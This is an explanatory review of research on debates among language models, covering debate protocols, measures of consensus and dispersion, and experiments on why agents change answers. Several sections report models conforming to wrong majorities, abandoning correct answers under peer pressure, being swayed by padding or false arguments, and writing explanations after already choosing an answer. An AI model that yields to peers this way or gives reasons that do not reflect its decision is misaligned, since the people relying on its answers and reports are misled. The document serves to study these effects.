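# Persuasion and Convergence in Debates Between Language Models

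## How language models debate and how the outcome is measured

In a debate between language models, several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns in the text it learned from. It usually picks each piece partly at random, so even copies of the same model can give different answers to debate. Researchers first ran such debates to get better answers to problems in mathematics and general knowledge. They now also run them on policy, politics and city planning, where there is no answer key, to study whether the models end up agreeing and which of them changed position.

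The field is young. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, of which 14 date from 2023 and 70 from 2025, even though the search ended in July of that year. The review found no widely accepted definition of debate. Some definitions require a common final answer, some do not, and some have a judge make the final decision. The review's own working definition requires at least two AI agents that discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds, so it excludes a single model that rereads its own work.

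Here, an agent is one running copy of a language model that takes part in a debate, and its peers are the other agents in that debate. A round is one pass in which every agent states or restates its answer.

### One debate, step by step

Suppose a school has 7 classes of 26 pupils and wants one pencil for each pupil. Pencils come in packs of 12. How many packs must the school buy? There are 182 pupils, and 15 packs hold only 180 pencils, so the answer is 16.

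Three agents, A, B and C, first answer on their own. Agent A calculates that 15 packs would leave two pupils without a pencil and answers 16. Agent B divides 182 by 12, gets a little over 15 and rounds down to 15. Agent C makes the same mistake. If the procedure stopped here and took a majority vote (the most common answer), the group would wrongly answer 15.

The agents then exchange answers. An ordinary program that takes no part in the debate builds a new prompt for each agent. Agent A's prompt contains the question, A's own earlier answer, and the answers and reasoning of B and C, followed by a request for an updated answer. B and C get equivalent prompts. An agent typically has no memory of the debate beyond the text in its prompt, so whoever designs the prompt decides what the agent can react to. In 86.1% of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues counted, the program passes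 messages on word for word. Some of the other designs shorten the messages first.

Then the agents revise their answers. Agent B reads A's remark about the two pupils and switches to 16. Agent C repeats 15, and A stays at 16. A vote now gives 16, by two to one, so the exchange has corrected the error. But A could just as well have dropped its correct answer to join its two peers, who had both answered 15.

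The agents can continue for more rounds until the debate meets a stopping condition. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) identifies three common ways to settle on an answer: a majority vote, a consensus with no remaining disagreement, or a judge's decision. Almost every system Tillmann reviewed also caps the number of rounds, because the agents might never agree. Among the 97 designs for which Motger and colleagues could identify how the answer was chosen, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required consensus.

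### What each agent has seen

The pencil debate was synchronous, meaning that all agents answered at once and saw one another's answers only in the next round. In a sequential debate, which some researchers call round-robin, agents speak in turn, and each sees what its peers have already said in that round. Motger and colleagues found the two arrangements about equally common, at 47.0% and 42.4% of designs, with most of the rest mixing them. The table shows what each agent sees, besides the question, when it speaks. In the sequential version, the agents speak in the order A, B, C.

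| Turn | Synchronous debate | Sequential debate |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, agent A | nothing | nothing |
| Round 1, agent B | nothing | A's first answer |
| Round 1, agent C | nothing | first answers of A and B |
| Round 2, agent A | all three first answers | all three first answers |
| Round 2, agent B | all three first answers | all three first answers, A's second answer |
| Round 2, agent C | all three first answers | all three first answers, second answers of A and B |

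In a sequential pencil debate, agent B would have read about the two pupils before giving its first answer, and might never have answered 15. If C had spoken first and A last, A would have seen the answer 15 twice before its own first turn. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran sequential debates with three agents and four rounds, so only the first of the twelve turns was independent of what a peer had said. They also asked the models every question separately, outside the debate, to establish their initial positions. Without that step, comparing an agent's first and last answers misses any influence that occurred before the agent first spoke.

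Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested both arrangements on the same 1,000 everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum where users judge who was at fault. Each debate ended when the models agreed, or after four rounds. Protocols also differ in how much of the debate each agent sees, so a protocol's name is at best a rough guide to what an agent has read. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026), for example, compares a protocol in which agents see only the current round's contributions with one in which they receive everything from earlier rounds.

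### The early results

The procedure in the pencil example follows *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). They used gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, mostly with three agents and two rounds. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote of several agents 69.0%, and a debate 81.8%. On 100 school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Debate's four-point lead over voting in school mathematics could be luck, since the paper reports margins of close to four points either way for each figure. Its 12.8-point lead in arithmetic is harder to attribute to luck.

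They also tested factual accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects rose from 63.9% for one agent to 71.1% after debate, and accuracy on short biographies of computer scientists rose from 66.0% to 73.8%. They did not report majority-vote results for these tasks. In some transcripts, every agent began with a wrong answer but the group finished with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

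Du and colleagues observed that the agents almost always settled on one answer, even though their paper describes debate as a multiplayer game in which convergence is not guaranteed. They called the agents "agreeable" and suggested that training on instructions and human feedback may have made them so. The agents quickly moved to a common answer when copies of the model disagreed on a factual question, but an agent was very hard to talk out of an answer that all copies had given from the start.

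How quickly the agents agreed depended on the wording of the prompt. In one version, Du and colleagues asked each agent to update its answer based on its peers' opinions. In another, they presented those opinions as additional advice, which left the agent more attached to its own solution. This more "stubborn" wording led to longer debates and more accurate final shared answers. Du and colleagues also saw debates settle on a wrong answer, which the agents then affirmed with confidence.

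Later work found limits to these gains. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 models and found that debate beat a single agent on most tasks but had no advantage over a majority vote across nine independent answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents correcting their own work in isolation matched or outdid debating agents on a set of hard exam questions.

### Debate among peers and debate before a judge

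The agents described so far try to answer a question and may change their minds on the way, but "debate" also refers to a different procedure. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for answer generation, in which models revise their responses to improve a joint answer, from debate for oversight, in which a judge hears competing arguments about an answer that the judge may be unable to produce or check alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for oversight in 2018, with humans as the intended judges.

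In a debate before a judge who cannot do the division, one agent might argue for 15 packs and another for 16, the correct answer. Neither debater needs to change its answer. The first agent's job is to defend 15 to the last round, and the outcome to measure is whether the judge picks 16. In a debate among peers, the same refusal to change answers would leave the group divided.

The relevant difference between procedures is whom the agents are trying to persuade, and the presence of a judge does not by itself determine that. A designated agent makes the final decision in 39.1% of the designs that Motger and colleagues counted, and some of the debaters in those designs revise their answers just as peers do. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents work towards a shared position for up to five rounds, and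 a moderator steps in only if they fail to reach one.

### Changed answers and consensus

The simplest measure of movement is the rate of changed answers, the share of agents whose last answer differs from their first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compute it separately for each model, as the share of quarrels on which the model changed its first verdict, whether or not the debate ended in agreement. Changes can also be counted turn by turn. An agent that goes from 15 to 16 and back to 15 has then changed twice, even though its first and last answers are the same. Qian reports both measures for debates on 50 opinion questions. Agents switched options in about 4 to 5% of turn-by-turn comparisons in two-member debates, and the final option matched the initial one in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons across all debates.

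A model may change its answer during a debate simply because it has to answer again, not because a peer persuaded it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a reflection control, in which the agents reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds without their peers' responses in the prompt. If 20% of answers changed in a debate and 12% changed under reflection, the exchange with peers would account for the 8-point difference.

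The consensus rate is the share of questions on which all agents end with the same answer. It depends heavily on whether the count includes questions on which they agreed from the start. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions and initially disagreed on only 1,048, so the consensus rate was already 79% before any discussion. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's synchronous debates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict immediately on 66.1% of the quarrels and came to agree on another 24.5%. They therefore reached consensus in about 91% of all cases, but the figure that describes the effect of discussion is 72%, the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus.

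### Dispersion, convergence and polarization

Consensus is all or nothing, and opinions can draw closer without meeting. For positions on a numerical scale, researchers measure dispersion, the standard deviation of the agents' positions: roughly, how far a typical agent sits from the group's average. With n agents at positions x₁ to xₙ and an average of m, it is

s = √[((x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²) / n].

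Convergence is a decrease in the differences between agents' positions over the debate. Pitre and colleagues measure it by subtracting the dispersion in the last round from the dispersion in the first. This works only when the distances between positions are meaningful. Options A and D on an exam are no further apart than A and B, so for multiple-choice questions they use entropy instead, which is zero when all agents choose the same option and grows as they spread over more of them.

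Computing the dispersion of opinions requires a numerical scale. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had agents rate six statements about electric-car subsidies, three for and three against, from 1 to 7 after every round. They converted the ratings into a position between −1 and +1. With equal weights, an agent that gives 6 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one scores +0.67. An agent that agrees equally with everything scores 0, so a tendency to agree with any statement isn't mistaken for an opinion. They also record how far the average agent moves and how many agents stay on their original side of zero. Dispersion alone would miss some of this movement. If an agent at −0.5 and an agent at +0.5 swap places, both have changed sides but the dispersion is still 0.5.

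Polarization here means a rise in the distance between opposed agents or camps during discussion. Dispersion can be large even when there are no camps. Three agents at −0.5 and three at +0.5 have a dispersion of 0.5. Six agents spaced evenly between −0.73 and +0.73 have almost the same dispersion, but they have not split into two groups. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, therefore distinguishes spread from two-peaked division, and notes that the distinction matters most at intermediate levels because the measures coincide at the extremes. Social psychologists also use the term "group polarization" when a whole group moves further in the direction it already leaned. Three agents that move from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to a shared 0.8 have polarized in that sense, even though they have converged completely.

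### Accuracy is a separate matter

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference answer, and it can be measured for individual agents or for the group's final choice. Xu and colleagues score the majority answer of the last round and count a debate without a majority as wrong. Questions of value or policy usually have no reference answer, so researchers can measure only movement and agreement.

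If agent C had miscounted in the pencil question and started at 14, the three agents' starting answers would be 16, 15 and 14, and the debate could end in any of these ways.

| Ending | Final answers of A, B, C | Agents that changed | Dispersion, first to last | Correct agents, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trade answers | 15, 14, 16 | 3 of 3 | 0.82 to 0.82 | 1 to 1 |
| All settle on 15 | 15, 15, 15 | 2 of 3 | 0.82 to 0 | 1 to 0 |
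| All settle on 16 | 16, 16, 16 | 2 of 3 | 0.82 to 0 | 1 to 3 |

When the agents trade answers, every agent's answer changes, but the group stays as divided as before. When they all settle on 15, they converge completely but lose the only correct answer they had. This outcome, in which all agents agree on an incorrect answer, is called wrong unanimity. Changed answers, consensus and dispersion have the same values here as in the debate that settles on the correct answer, 16.

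Actual debates also produce unanimous wrong answers. In three open models, Batra and colleagues found them 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than under the reflection control, while accuracy was only slightly higher than that of a majority vote on the first answers. On 100 exam questions, Pitre and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.20 between consensus and correctness, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few questions, correlations this small are hard to distinguish from zero.

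## Why a model changes its answer

In the pencil debate, agent B switched from 15 to 16 after reading A's remark about the two pupils. We can't tell from the transcript whether the remark persuaded B. B might have caught its rounding mistake on any second attempt, even without seeing a peer's answer, or it might have switched merely because a peer had answered 16.

A model can change its answer because it reconsidered the question, because it conformed to a peer's answer without seeing any reasoning, or because a peer's reasoning persuaded it. To tell these apart, researchers have to run the same agent several times from the same starting answer and vary what it reads.

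### One second round, run three ways

For *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, researchers did this on the 1,048 exam questions that had divided five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice collection, and eight of them had missing data. That left 1,040 questions with five agents each, or 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. For every pair, they ran the second round three times from the same first answer:

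- In the reflection control, the agent saw the question and its own first answer, with a request to reconsider.
- In the bare-answer run, it also saw the answers of its four peers.
- In the full run, it saw the peers' answers and the reasoning behind them.

The researchers counted a pair as reconsideration if the agent changed its answer in the reflection control, whatever happened in the other runs. They counted it as conformity if the agent kept its answer there but switched to a peer's answer in the bare-answer run. Some agents kept their answer in both runs and adopted a peer's only when they could read the reasoning.

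| What the agent did | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer without seeing any peer | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Adopted a peer's bare answer | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted a peer's answer only with the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Kept its answer in all three runs | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Reconsideration alone is the largest cause of change. Agents changed their answers 2,436 times in the bare-answer run, but in 1,342 of those cases the same agent had also changed its answer in the reflection control, where it saw no peers, though not always to the same option. Without the control, peer influence would have appeared far larger. In the 3,277 pairs where the agent kept its answer in the control, it conformed 960 times, or 29.3%.

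The table's 487 cases don't show that bare answers have twice the influence of arguments. An agent that switched after seeing a bare answer could no longer count as persuaded by reasoning, even if the reasoning would also have persuaded it.

The control also has some noise. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same first-round prompt three times, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question differed. An agent that keeps its answer in one reflection run might change it in another, so some of the 960 changes may have had nothing to do with peers. The wording of the instruction also matters. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers on that set when told to answer the question again, and 16.7% when told to reconsider it. The 37% in the table is higher still, at least partly because it covers only questions on which copies of the model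 had already disagreed.

### Changes for better and for worse

The researchers also checked each change against the answer key.

| Cause of the change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Conformity to a bare answer | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peer's reasoning only | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reconsideration corrected the most wrong answers relative to the number of right answers it spoiled. Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled. Changes that required a peer's reasoning spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected, but the difference of 20 cases could easily be due to chance.

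Peers helped so little partly because they often didn't have the right answer either. Of the 1,811 agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it in the reflection control, 891 had no peer with the right answer, and only 205 had a majority of correct peers. GPT-4o did show some ability to recognize the right answer when a peer had it. Among agents with similar numbers of peers who agreed with them, about 33% of those that were wrong switched to the right answer after seeing bare answers, while about 24% of those that were right switched to a wrong one.

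Agents were much more likely to adopt an answer when more of their peers gave it. In a separate test, the researchers took 250 questions that an agent had got wrong and made up answers for its four peers, without any reasoning. With no correct peer, 5.6% of the agents ended with the right answer. This rose to 14.0% with one correct peer against three who agreed on a wrong answer, 61.2% with two correct peers, and 89.2% with three.

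The same pull also leads agents to abandon correct answers. In the main experiment, 98 agents had a correct answer that none of their four peers shared. In the bare-answer run, 68.4% of them gave it up for a peer's answer, and in the full run 95.9% did. When three of the four peers shared the correct answer, about 6% of agents abandoned it in either run.

These gains and losses cancelled out in the group vote. A majority vote on the first answers was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions, rising to 77.35% after either reflection or a full exchange of reasoning. Compared with reflection, the exchange corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong, while using 57% more text. On the disputed questions, 45.9% of individual agents' answers were right after the exchange, against 42.2% after reflection, but this improvement didn't make the majority vote more accurate. The test was a single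 round among copies of one model, so it provides little evidence about longer debates or mixed groups.

### How much models differ

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions. In the reflection control, they changed 11.9% of their answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The published counts imply that, among the agents that kept their answers in that control, about 22% conformed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39% for Qwen3-Plus, compared with 29% for GPT-4o.

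Qwen3-Plus also shows why subtracting the reflection rate from the debate rate can mislead. It changed 74.1% of its answers without peers but only 47.8% when it saw their bare answers. Subtraction would put peer influence at minus 26 points, even though more than a third of the steady agents adopted a peer's answer. The researchers suggest that seeing peers' answers may stabilize a model that would otherwise change its own. Comparing the two conditions for each agent and question can show both effects, one of which is hidden when only the averages are subtracted.

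All these conformity rates come from questions on which the model was unsure, or at least inconsistent. The researchers also collected 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus both answered correctly at first, then showed each model three peers with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in only 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%.

Newer models also seem to follow a group mainly when they already find its answer plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed the words it used and how often. It then chose between words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten invented participants, who gave no reasons, had all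 picked the word it chose less often.

When the model had often written that word itself, the share of times it chose the word rose by 22 points with one participant and by 49 points with ten. When the model had never written the word, but the word was close in meaning to its favourite, the rise with ten participants was 30 points. It was zero for words far in meaning from the favourite. With ten participants and a word the model had often written, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

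This design needs no separate reflection control, because it compares two sets of a hundred answers and ordinary randomness affects both. But the task was choosing a word, with no debate, and most of the competing words were reasonable. The result shows that consensus alone can move a current model from one acceptable option to another, which is much less alarming than a model giving up something it knows.

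An agent can change its answer and still retain what led it to the old one. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that gave in to a majority still represented their original premise internally, though how strongly varied. In Qwen3.5-4B, where 8% of agents gave in, the representation was no weaker than in agents whose peers had agreed with them. In a Llama model, where 90% gave in, it was only 6% as strong. The two models in between didn't fit this pattern, and *Silent Dissent* treats the comparison only as an observation.

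### Answers that come before the reasons

When an agent changes its answer in a debate, it usually writes a paragraph explaining why. Batra and colleagues tested whether that explanation is related to the decision. They used three small open models, whose internal probabilities they could read, and 2,400 questions on knowledge, values and safety.

The researchers took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, cut off the written reasoning at some point, and added the words that introduce a final answer. They then checked which option the model rated most likely. When they cut at the very start, the agent had read its peers' messages but had not yet written any reasoning of its own. The table shows how often the top-rated option at that point was already the new answer the agent went on to give.

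| Model | Changes in debate | Changes in the reflection control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

An agent that changes its answer in a debate often has the new answer before it starts writing, whereas an agent without peers usually reaches it while writing. When interrupted at the start, agents that kept their answers gave the same answer in 97 to 99% of cases, so the interruption doesn't simply produce random choices. This also suggests that these models rarely lean towards a peer's answer and then return to their own as they reason.

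Batra and colleagues ran two further checks on Qwen3.5-9B. When they replaced the missing reasoning with a neutral sentence repeated to the same length, the gap between debate and reflection stayed at about 47 points. When they instead inserted reasoning that the model had written for a different question, the gap shrank to 4.6 points, mostly because the match in reflection rose to 48.0%, while the match in debate fell only to 52.6%. Unrelated reasoning clearly disturbs the measurement, but it doesn't remove the early lean towards the new answer.

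An agent that switches to its peers' answer before writing its reasons may well have been persuaded by their reasoning, which it had already read. The explanation it writes afterward can't have caused the switch, and probably works more as a justification.

### How much the peer's reasoning contributes

To find out what the reasoning contributes, Batra and colleagues needed a measure more sensitive than a count of changed answers. They used the log-odds margin. If X is the agent's own previous answer, Y is the answer of a peer who disagrees, and p is the probability the model gives to each, the margin is

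m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

The margin is negative when the model gives its own answer a higher probability than the peer's, zero when the two are equal, and positive when the peer's is higher. Suppose agent B gives its own answer, 15, a probability of 60% and A's answer, 16, a probability of 20%. The margin is log 0.2 − log 0.6, or about −1.10. If reading A's message changes the probabilities to 30% for 15 and 60% for 16, the margin rises by 1.79 to +0.69. The odds of 16 against 15 have then become six times as large, going from 1:3 to 2:1. A smaller rise might leave B's answer at 15 but would still show that the message had some effect.

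Batra and colleagues gave each agent four versions of its peers' messages: the complete text, the final-answer lines alone, the reasoning without those lines, and no message. On Qwen3.5-9B, the complete text raised the margin by 1.95 compared with no message. The answers alone raised it by 0.59, which multiplied the odds of the peer's option over the agent's own by about 1.8. The reasoning alone raised it by 1.31, which multiplied those odds by about 3.7. The reasoning's share of the sum of these two effects was 69%. On Gemma-4-E4B, its share was 60%. On questions about values, it was between 66% and 70% in all three models.

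Most of the measured influence came from the reasoning that the agents read. This is consistent with the early answers, because both measurements were made before the agent had written anything. However, it doesn't prove that reasoning caused any particular change, because the margins cover all first-round cases with a disagreeing peer, including those in which the agent never changed its answer.

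The split between answer and reasoning is also flawed, because removing the last line of a response doesn't remove the answer if the reasoning has already given it away. For example, a peer that writes that 15 packs leave two pupils without a pencil has implied that the answer is 16. If both parts convey the answer, their separate effects should add up to more than the effect of the complete message. That happened on Gemma-4-E4B, where the sum exceeded the complete message's effect by 0.43. On Qwen3.5-9B the two were almost equal, and on Llama-3.1-8B the sum fell short by 0.69. The 69% is therefore best read as the share due to everything in the message except its last line.

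### Arguments, padding and long reasoning

Text can change an agent's answer without being a good argument. A further experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* had a single peer give a wrong answer and varied what accompanied it. Each prompt presented the correct option as the agent's own earlier answer. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong one. These rates are much higher than in an ordinary debate because the researchers chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead.

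| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Empty text in the style of reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A false argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The empty text contained statements such as that the answer suited the overall context of the question, but it never discussed the question itself. It misled GPT-4o more often than a plain claim did, Qwen3-Plus about equally often, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only half as often. A specific false argument misled all three models most often. The models evidently responded to the argument's content, but not well enough to detect that it was wrong. The specific arguments were also about 100 tokens longer than the empty text (a token is a word or piece of a word), so length may have contributed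 to their effect.

Longer messages are much more persuasive in some settings. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out a long passage of "thinking" before they answer. They paired seven models with one another, switching the thinking on and off where they could. On exam questions, the listener began with the correct answer, and the persuader sent one message arguing for a wrong one. When the message included the persuader's thinking, the listener switched to the wrong answer an average of 21 percentage points more often.

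A persuader's thinking generally helped only when the listener could see it. When the persuader thought at length but sent only its finished argument, persuasion fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that thinking sometimes introduces conflicting material into the persuader's argument.

They then replaced the thinking with other text. Here is how often the listener switched in each version.

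| Text added to the persuader's argument | Listeners persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding was nearly as persuasive as real thinking, and repetition was more persuasive. Some of the 69% reported by Batra and colleagues could therefore be an effect of length, since their reasoning-only messages were much longer than a final-answer line. But length can't explain all of these results. Another model's thinking on the same question, which may well have pointed to a different answer, made the persuader less convincing than no thinking did, and empty text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to yield. The evidence supports the claim that a peer's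 reasoning sways agents and that its content plays a part, but gives much less support to the idea that agents weigh the quality of that reasoning.

Thinking also made listeners harder to persuade. With their own thinking switched on, they yielded to wrong answers 3.4 points less often when the persuader's thinking was hidden, and 10.4 points less often when it was visible. An instruction to think step by step had a smaller effect on ordinary models. The exact figures may depend on the positions of the options, because the correct answer was always A and the persuader always argued for D. Swapping the two positions in a test changed the rates but not the ranking of models.

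Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a similar effect in 12 open models facing seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 13.3% of cases when they replied at once and 6.7% when they reasoned first. Reasoning also helped the models solve the questions, which may account for part of the difference. Soffer and colleagues cite work by Qu, Fu and Hu in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct consensus. A model that reasons at length thus tends to yield less and, as long as it shows its thinking, to persuade more, whether or not it is right.

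### Who seems to be speaking

A response can influence a model more when it is labelled as the model's own. A debate prompt usually labels one response as the agent's earlier opinion and the others as its peers'. Batra and colleagues swapped the texts under these labels without changing their wording. When a peer's response appeared under the agent's own label, the log-odds of that response's answer over its rival rose by 0.75 on Qwen3.5-9B, 1.09 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.30 on Gemma-4-E4B, which multiplied the odds by roughly two to four. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt changed the log-odds by about 0.03 at most. An agent's inertia, its tendency to repeat its earlier answer, may therefore depend partly on the label as well as on the content.

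Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found the opposite, that agents tended to favour a peer's answer over their own when labels showed whose was whose. They ran debates between copies of the same model and counted how often an agent that disagreed with its peer then adopted the peer's answer or repeated its own. If agents ignored the labels, the two outcomes should be about equally common on average, because either copy was equally likely to hold either answer. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B agents adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept their own 19.2% of the time. Without the labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels biased agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations.

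Llama-3.1-8B gave contradictory results in the two papers, so a difference between models can't fully explain the contradiction. The methods also differ. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels and measured the model's preference before it wrote anything, while Choi and colleagues removed the labels and counted the answers the agents then gave. Perhaps a model initially favours text under its own label but then treats a request to update its opinion as a hint to change it. Neither paper tests that explanation.

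Batra and colleagues also described the peer to the agent as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They kept the peer's message the same. The table gives the change in the margin towards the peer's answer.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
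| From ordinary person to professor | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| From poor to strong track record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Track record mattered more than status in every model. The title of professor did not make up for a poor record in any model, and it had almost no effect on two of them. Batra and colleagues could usually tell from Qwen3.5-9B's internal state whether the peer was a professor, but the title barely affected the model's choice. Giving more weight to past accuracy than to rank seems sensible, but the track record in these prompts was only an unsupported phrase in brackets, which any agent or designer could have written.

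Labels that give no information about accuracy can have similar effects. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to Group Blue and that others belonged to Blue or Green, without explaining the groups. When seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it in 16.4% of cases if the peers were Blue, 4.2% if they were Green, and 13.3% if there were no groups. Describing the peers as safety-aligned raised the rate to 19.6%, and describing them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%.

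A peer with the right answer didn't reliably keep a model from following a wrong majority. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on human conformity, a single ally cut the rate at which people followed a wrong majority from about 32% to 5.5%. When the wrong majority belonged to a model's own group, adding a correct peer from the other group raised the model's agreement with the majority from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over several kinds of group label. When the models reasoned before answering, that increase disappeared, and most other effects of group membership became too small to distinguish from chance.

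## How far discussion brings models together

On questions of value or policy, an agent can move part of the way toward a peer's opinion. For example, an agent that rates a proposed road toll at 20 out of 100 might move to 35 after reading a peer that rates it at 80. Whether repeated steps lead to agreement depends on their size and on what the agent retains from one step to the next.

### Two models of opinion averaging

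Researchers describe such steps with two mathematical models that were first meant for human groups. In the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent takes a weighted average of its own current opinion and its peers' opinions in every round. If xᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion after t rounds and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, then

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t).

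An agent's weights are never negative and add up to 1. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, keeps each agent tied to its first opinion, xᵢ(0). The agent gives the average of the others a weight of g and its own first opinion the rest:

xᵢ(t+1) = g[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + (1 − g)xᵢ(0).

Suppose agent A starts at 0 and agent B at 100, and each gives the other's opinion a weight of g. Under DeGroot averaging, A's next opinion is (1 − g) times its current opinion plus g times B's. Each round multiplies the difference between their opinions by 1 − 2g, so the gap shrinks towards zero whether g is 0.15 or 0.43.

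Under Friedkin–Johnsen, A's next opinion is (1 − g) times 0 plus g times B's current opinion, and B's is (1 − g) times 100 plus g times A's. Subtracting one from the other shows that the new gap is 100(1 − g) minus g times the old gap. The gap D stops changing when D = 100(1 − g) − gD, which gives

D = 100(1 − g)/(1 + g).

That is about 74 for g = 0.15 and 40 for g = 0.43. The table follows the gap round by round.

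| Rounds completed | DeGroot, g = 0.15 | DeGroot, g = 0.43 | Friedkin–Johnsen, g = 0.15 | Friedkin–Johnsen, g = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 14 | 70 | 14 |
| 2 | 49 | 2.0 | 74.5 | 51.0 |
| 3 | 34.3 | 0.3 | 73.8 | 35.1 |
| Very many | 0 | 0 | 73.9 | 39.9 |

After one round the gap is the same under both models, so a single exchange isn't enough to tell which of them describes an agent better. Under Friedkin–Johnsen the gap then widens again, because each agent now reads a more moderate peer while its own first opinion still has the same weight.

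The DeGroot model also predicts where a group will end up. If influence can pass between any two agents, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion, all of them approach the same value. That value is an average of their starting opinions, weighted toward the agents that are more central in the network. In the example it is 50. If a group settles well away from this value, its agents did something other than average their opinions.

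### How far one peer moves an agent

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured g in actual language models and called it the coupling gain. Opinions range from 0 to 100, and an agent reads the opinion of one peer. Yang varied only the peer's opinion and recorded the agent's updated opinion each time. The coupling gain is the slope of the line through these results. If raising the peer's opinion from 20 to 80 raises the agent's updated opinion from 46 to 55, the gain is 9/60, or 0.15. An agent that ignores its peer has a gain of 0, and one that adopts whatever opinion it reads has a gain of 1. Movement that would happen regardless of the peer's opinion doesn't affect the slope, so this measure doesn't need a separate reflection control.

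The gain was 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.18 for GPT-5.5, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 for Qwen 3.7 Max and 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With 20 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals were narrow enough to separate all five models, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

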